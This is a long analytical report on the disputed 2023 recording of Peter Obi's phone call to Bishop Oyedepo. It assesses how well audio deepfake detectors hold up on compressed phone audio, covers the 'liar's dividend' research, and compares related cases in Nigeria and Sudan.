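A traditional phone line carries only frequencies between about 300 and 3,400 hertz, so a recorded call has lost detail before anyone uploads it. Compression then discards sounds that listeners are unlikely to miss, which can include the faint traces a speech generator leaves. Each further round of compression removes more of these traces and adds distortions that a detector can mistake for signs of AI. Compression can also smooth out the small jump in background noise where an editor has joined two pieces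 of audio.

*Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz, 2026) measured how compression affected a simple detector that used 36 features of speech. The detector's threshold was set so that it mistook real speech for fake and fake speech for real at the same rate. That error rate rose from 9.5% to 23.5% when the test audio had been through compression that was not included in the detector's training. *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) also found more errors as compression became heavier.

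A file's format can change a detector's result. The strongest detector that Gris and colleagues tested flagged 18.7% of genuine speech as fake after conversion to MP3, and 94.8% after conversion to OGG, another common format. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports similar false alarms with newer, AI-based compression. Anyone who downloaded the Obi recording from Twitter and converted it for a detector could have changed the result.

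### Checks of fact

PRNigeria also checked details in the conversation, which was a better idea than most of the software tests. The caller says, "I am in Onitsha now." PRNigeria found that Obi had tweeted on 23 February, two days before the election, that he had just arrived in Onitsha.

The bishop mentions his review "Nigeria Going Forward" and says he is releasing the second one "today". PRNigeria wrote that "a quick online check confirmed this", but gave no link or date. The date would have shown which day the call took place, and someone could then have checked where Obi was that day.

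The tweet does not settle the objection that Obi would have voted in Agulu rather than Onitsha, because a visit on Thursday does not show where he would vote on Saturday. In the line that PRNigeria quotes, the caller says only where he is. If he also says that he will vote there, that is a small oddity.

The recording starts before the bishop answers, which is weak evidence either way. An intercepted call could start there, but a forger could also have added the wait to make the call sound convincing.

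The matching details are evidence against a careless forgery, because someone who invented the whole conversation without doing research would probably have got Obi's location or the bishop's message wrong. They are much weaker evidence against a careful forgery, since both details were public. They are no evidence against an edit, because a real call would still contain the right details after someone had cut or inserted one sentence.

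### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

Detectors have improved much since the recording came out, but their accuracy still depends heavily on the audio. Chandra and colleagues collected 56.5 hours of audio in 42 languages, mostly from social media and from people who suspected it was fake. Three open-source detectors that had been nearly perfect on older tests were right only 36% to 48% of the time on this audio. The best commercial detector was right 89% of the time, and the researchers expected trained human analysts to reach at least 90%.

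Even that 89% may be too high, because the researchers' labels partly depended on the kind of software under test. When they could not trace an audio clip to its source, they labelled it fake only if at least two commercial detectors flagged it and there was another reason for suspicion, such as an unnatural sound or an implausible situation. But they never labelled a clip from detector results alone, which is a stricter rule than most of the people who tested the Obi recording followed.

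By October 2026, 13 of the 28 detectors in the Podonos comparison were more than 95% accurate. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026), in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, report that their company's two models came first with 99.93% accuracy, or three mistakes in 4,524 clips. This is far better than anything available to FIJ or PRNigeria. But the clips are a much easier test than the Obi recording. They are in English, last less than five seconds on average and come largely from clean studio or audiobook speech. Podonos has also made telephone versions, but Selvarajan and colleagues found no published results for those.

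A summary of *On Deepfake Voice Detection* reports that detectors trained on audio that had passed through phone networks were 57% more accurate on a real-world test than detectors trained on conventional data.

Detectors are still weak at catching small edits. Gris and colleagues used an AI model to choose a minimal change that would alter the meaning of a politician's statement, such as adding "not", and then generated the new words in the speaker's voice. Their strongest detector caught 9.5% of these edits. It examines only the first four seconds of a file, so many of the edits were outside the part it analysed. When the researchers ran it on overlapping pieces of the whole recording, it still caught only 16%. The disputed sentence in the Obi recording comes more than a minute in, so a detector limited to the first four seconds would not analyse it.

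It is also unclear how the speakers' accents would affect a detector. Gris and colleagues cite an audit of six detectors that found most of them biased by gender, age or accent, with more false alarms for men. In their own tests, the speaker's region within Brazil made a difference of only 2.3 percentage points. Chandra and colleagues found that even retrained detectors were about 7 points less accurate on languages other than English. None of these studies gives a separate figure for Nigerian-accented English or for phone calls between Nigerians, so a high score on clean American or British speech is not a good estimate of how a detector would do on this recording.

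### What a proper examination would need

An examiner would most need the original file, preferably with the device that recorded it. The Gazette holds the earliest known copy, and its source may have the original. Metadata in the original could show when and how someone recorded the call. Saving an edited version usually leaves traces of a second round of compression, which are easier to find before Twitter and WhatsApp compress the file again.

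The examiner would then look for signs of splicing, especially around "This is a religious war". Chijioke reports that Lawrence Abu Hamdan, who directs the audio investigation group Earshot, told journalists that additions usually leave "irregular breaks in the electro-magnetic interference", the faint electrical hum in many recordings. A phone line filters out the lowest part of this hum, so it might be hard to show that the hum is unbroken here, even with the original recording.

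Any detector or speaker comparison would need controls. The examiner could collect genuine phone recordings of Obi and Oyedepo, clone both men's voices with the tools of early 2023, and compress all the samples the same way as the disputed file. Running the software on them would show how often it was wrong on this kind of audio. No one who tested the recording reported doing this.

Phone records could show the date and length of the call that Obi says he made, without any audio analysis. If the call lasted much longer than the published file, which runs 4 minutes and 17 seconds, part of the conversation is missing, as Obienyem claimed.

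## What the deepfake claim did: later politics, similar cases and research

### The liar's dividend

In 2019 the American law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron described the "liar's dividend", the advantage a public figure gains by dismissing a true recording or report as fake. As people become more aware that convincing forgeries exist, it becomes easier to believe that an embarrassing recording is fake.

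The term "liar's dividend" fits the campaign's statement of 2 April 2023 fairly well. By calling the file a deepfake, Obi's spokesmen implied that a machine had invented the conversation, but a month later Obi confirmed that he and the bishop had spoken. Whether the term also fits the claim that the recording was edited depends on whether Obi said "This is a religious war". If he did, his denial was an attempt to dismiss real evidence as fake. If someone inserted those words or cut a longer sentence down to them, he was right that the recording had been falsified.

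Many of the people who blamed AI were probably sincere. Obi's supporters blamed it before his campaign did, and few of them could have known whether he had phoned anyone. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2025), a study of wartime Sudan, uses the term "perceived deepfake" for real footage that its audience rejects as AI-made. Early in Sudan's war, supporters of the army claimed that the rival commander, Muhammad Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti, was dead and that videos of him alive were fake. Like Obi's supporters, they had reasons to want their claim to be true. Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking organisation, surveyed 378 people who had since seen a video of Hemedti, and only 52.6% believed it was real.

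If only one sentence was forged, the deepfake claim may have hurt Obi. A column in Daily Trust argued that the claim stopped being persuasive as soon as Okonkwo, Obi's spokesman, tried to explain the call's context. After Obi's admission, anyone who suspected an edit was defending a campaign that had already overstated its case.

### Experiments on false claims of fakery

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five online experiments with 15,287 American adults, run between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant read or watched a real story about one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, making an insensitive or embarrassing remark. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others saw a false claim, written by the researchers, that the story was misinformation. One version of the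 claim stressed how hard it has become to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents. Participants then rated whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

The table shows how much each claim changed support, in standard deviations, compared with saying nothing.

| Evidence shown | Claim stressing uncertainty | Claim blaming opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Text, four experiments combined | +0.17 | +0.21 |
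| Video, February 2021 | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Video, November 2022 | No significant effect | +0.14 |
| Sound alone | Not tested | Not tested |

Political psychologists consider an effect of 0.2 medium-sized. In the first experiment, about 44% of people who read the story and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read either false claim.

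The effect on belief was less consistent. In the last experiment, which used the most direct question (whether the politician had "really said" the words), belief fell from 44% to about 35%. Three of the earlier experiments used a vaguer question and found no significant change. Some participants may have become more supportive without becoming less sure that the story was true.

The word "deepfake" may also add little to an ordinary denial. In a separate experiment, claiming misinformation produced 0.10 standard deviations more support than apologising, but only 0.06 more than a plain denial, a difference that could be due to chance. Obi had moved to a plain denial by the time of his Arise interview.

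Schiff and colleagues leave audio without video as a question for future research. Some people heard the "Yes Daddy" recording, while others only read quotations from it. The readers were in roughly the same position as the study's text groups, where false claims worked. People who heard a familiar voice may have been harder to persuade, as the video groups were, but nobody has tested this.

Obi's tweets of 5 April resembled the version that blamed opponents, because he presented the audio as a government distraction from a stolen election. In the experiments, that version raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among supporters of the politician's party and by 0.17 among supporters of the other party. But the participants saw a story about someone who had left politics, followed immediately by a single rebuttal. Obi was still seeking the presidency, and Nigerians heard several incompatible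 explanations from his camp.

In one experiment, a fact-check that rejected the politician's claim removed the gain in support, which was only 0.08. Nigerians had no comparable correction in April 2023, because they could find tests that supported either side. Schiff and colleagues suggest that politicians who truthfully call a video a deepfake may gain little by saying so. If the same is true of audio, Obi would have struggled to clear his name even if someone had forged the sentence.

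### Atiku, Tambuwal and Okowa, February 2023

A doctored recording of another presidential candidate had circulated weeks before the Obi recording appeared. On 24 February 2023, the day before the election, an audio file spread on Twitter and WhatsApp in which Atiku Abubakar appeared to plot to rig the vote with his running mate, Ifeanyi Okowa, and his campaign's director-general, Aminu Tambuwal. Shibayan (2023) judged it fake the same day in a fact-check for TheCable, *Viral audio of Atiku, Tambuwal and Okowa plotting to rig election*.

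Shibayan called the file a deepfake, citing a dictionary definition that covers any convincing alteration. But the fact-check describes ordinary editing, in which someone cut clips from old speeches and joined them into an incoherent conversation with odd pauses and changes in the background noise. The voice saying "rig" belonged to none of the three men. These are good reasons to reject the recording, though Shibayan doesn't name the speeches the clips came from.

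The software evidence is much weaker. Shibayan ran the file through Deepware, which FIJ and PRNigeria also later used, and reported that "further checks" had found it "manipulated by over 90 percent". Deepware scans faces, so if the 90% figure came from it, the figure may describe a picture attached to the audio. The verdict on Atiku's recording was probably right, but it made Deepware seem more reliable than it had been shown to be.

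The case made the claim by Obi's campaign more plausible, because a fake recording of one of his rivals had just gone viral. It also showed that someone could fake a recording without AI.

### Mubarak Ardol, July 2023

The clearest example of a politician falsely blaming AI comes from Sudan. In July 2023 a recording spread of the politician Mubarak Ardol and two other men giving embarrassing opinions of the 2018 revolution and of well-known political leaders. Ardol posted a "Joint Public Statement" on Twitter for himself and one of the others, Nour Al-Daem Taha. He said that their opponents had made the recording with AI from publicly available samples of their voices. Mohamed reports that later investigations showed the recording was authentic.

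To measure the public's reaction, Mohamed collected the most-liked replies to Ardol's post and labelled each by whether its writer trusted the post. Of 105 replies, 96 (91.4%) rejected Ardol's claim that the recording was AI-made, three (2.9%) expressed uncertainty and two (1.9%) believed him.

The most common reason commenters gave was that AI could not have produced such a conversation, with its inside jokes, local slang and a moment where two voices overlap. Overlapping speech also counts against the theory that someone generated the whole Obi call with AI. Other commenters relied on Ardol's reputation, and one told him that he wasn't important enough for anyone to fake.

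Mohamed made the same count for a real deepfake, a cloned voice of Sudan's army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, that the Israeli news presenter Jonny Gould posted in March 2024. Ten of the 106 most-liked replies trusted the post and 87 did not. But the critics mostly attacked Gould's motives or defended the army, and only about a tenth of the reasons they gave concerned AI or fakery. Some of the critics thought the recording was genuine and objected only to how Gould described it.

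These figures don't measure what Sudanese people in general believed. People who reply to political posts tend to be more vocal than those who only read them, and choosing the most-liked replies favours the majority view. Mohamed also found it hard to tell from comments when people were unsure. Still, the figures suggest that blaming AI doesn't automatically convince people, even when voice cloning is in the news. Ardol seems to have had few defenders on Twitter, while Obi had a large movement of supporters who were already looking for a reason to reject the recording.

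### The Tinubu voice notes, May 2026

In late May 2026, a TikTok video appeared to show the activist Martins Otse, known as VeryDarkMan, playing three leaked voice notes from President Tinubu. In them, a voice like Tinubu's says he won't end the country's insecurity because it helps his party raise money, and that he asked Peter Obi to step down for him but Obi refused.

The fact-checking organisation Dubawa found the original video on VeryDarkMan's Instagram account. According to Dubawa's *The truth behind VDM’s purported voice note linked to President Tinubu* (2026), he had been reacting to an old campaign clip in which Tinubu promised electricity, and someone had replaced the clip with the voice notes. An AI-generated summary in *AI-Generated Deepfake Audio Sparks Political Controversy in Nigeria*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, still blames VeryDarkMan for circulating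 the audio.

Dubawa then tested the audio with Hiya, a program that scores how authentic a voice is, and tested two genuine speeches by Tinubu for comparison.

| Audio | Hiya authenticity score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| First voice note | 45 |
| Second voice note | 2 |
| Third voice note | 48 |
| Tinubu's Eid message | 97 |
| Tinubu's speech at his party's primaries | 77 |

A second program, Deepfake Voice Detection, gave the audio from the whole video a score of 25% and labelled it a "potential deepfake". Dubawa concluded that the voice notes were fake.

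The second note's score is hard to explain away, but the other two are near the middle of the scale. The genuine speeches came from television coverage, while the notes came from an edited TikTok video, so sound quality could account for some of the gap. Dubawa could have checked this by editing and compressing a genuine speech in the same way. Its listening evidence is also less consistent than it suggests. Dubawa heard no pauses in the notes, but the program it cites as confirmation listed "unnatural pauses" among the signs of AI.

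Even so, Dubawa's check was much better than those of April 2023. Unlike FIJ and PRNigeria, Dubawa used programs designed for voices, published the result for each note and tested one program on genuine speech by the same man. Its best evidence was the Instagram post, which showed without any detector that someone had altered the video. Nobody has been able to check the Obi recording this way because no earlier or longer version is public.

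### The recording in the 2027 campaign

Obi has since left Labour and is now the presidential candidate of the Nigeria Democratic Congress (NDC) for the 2027 election. He regularly tells Nigerians not to vote by religion. At a meeting of opposition groups in Abuja in May 2025 he said, "We voted religion. Let's vote competence." Peoples Gazette's *‘Yes Daddy’: We voted religion; Nigerians should choose capacity in 2027 election* (2025) presented this as a reversal of what he had told the bishop. But "we" could mean Nigerian voters in general, including those who backed the Muslim-Muslim ticket, so the quote isn't an admission.

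He made a similar appeal when he began his campaign in Onitsha in August 2026, saying Nigerians should reject campaigns "driven by propaganda, ethnicity and religion". Peoples Gazette put the "religious war" quotation directly under its headline. Obi had also publicly rejected religious appeals before the recording came out, so these speeches do not show whether it changed his approach.

Obi's rivals now use the recording mostly as an insult. Festus Keyamo, the spokesman for Tinubu's 2023 campaign, wrote at the time that he had "confirmed the authenticity" of the audio, Leadership reported, though he did not say how in the quoted post. In September 2026, during an argument over Obi's financial record as governor of Anambra, Keyamo, now the aviation minister, promised that Nigerians would check every claim of the "yes-daddy" man, according to *Obi got away with lies in 2023; Nigerians ready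 to fact-check him* (Wahab, 2026). The nickname does not depend on whether the disputed sentence was forged, because Obi did not dispute the words "Yes Daddy" when he admitted the call.

Other writers treat the disputed sentence itself as fact. Joshua Omojuwa's hostile ThisDay column of 4 December, *An Obedient Masterclass in Moral Gymnastics* (2026), includes the call in a long list of Obi's alleged failings. Omojuwa writes that Obi phoned Oyedepo and described the election as "a religious war", and does not mention Obi's denial.

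Nobody quoted in these 2026 articles calls the recording a deepfake, although Chijioke's guide for journalists still did so in 2025.

Okonkwo, the first spokesman to accept the recording, is now a member of the rival African Democratic Congress (ADC). He and Obi fell out after Obi left that party for the NDC, and Obi's defamation suit against him concerns Okonkwo's allegations about payments by people seeking NDC nominations. Ndagi (2026) reports in *Okonkwo Releases ‘WhatsApp Chats’ To Back Bribery Claims Against Peter Obi* that Okonkwo suggested a court case could bring out more of what he learned as Obi's spokesman. The quarrel can't explain what he said about the recording in 2023, when his job was to defend Obi, but anything he says about it now would deserve more suspicion.

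No known poll or study has measured how the recording, or the claim that it was fake, affected opinion of Obi. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Political Education of Peter Obi*, written before he joined the NDC, argues that his religious appeal won votes in the "worrisome places" of the Middle Belt, citing his wins in Plateau and Nasarawa and his strong result in Benue. But the states that worry the caller in the recording are Kogi, Kwara and Niger. The analysis also covers Obi's appeal to Christians before the vote, not the public's reaction to the recording afterwards.
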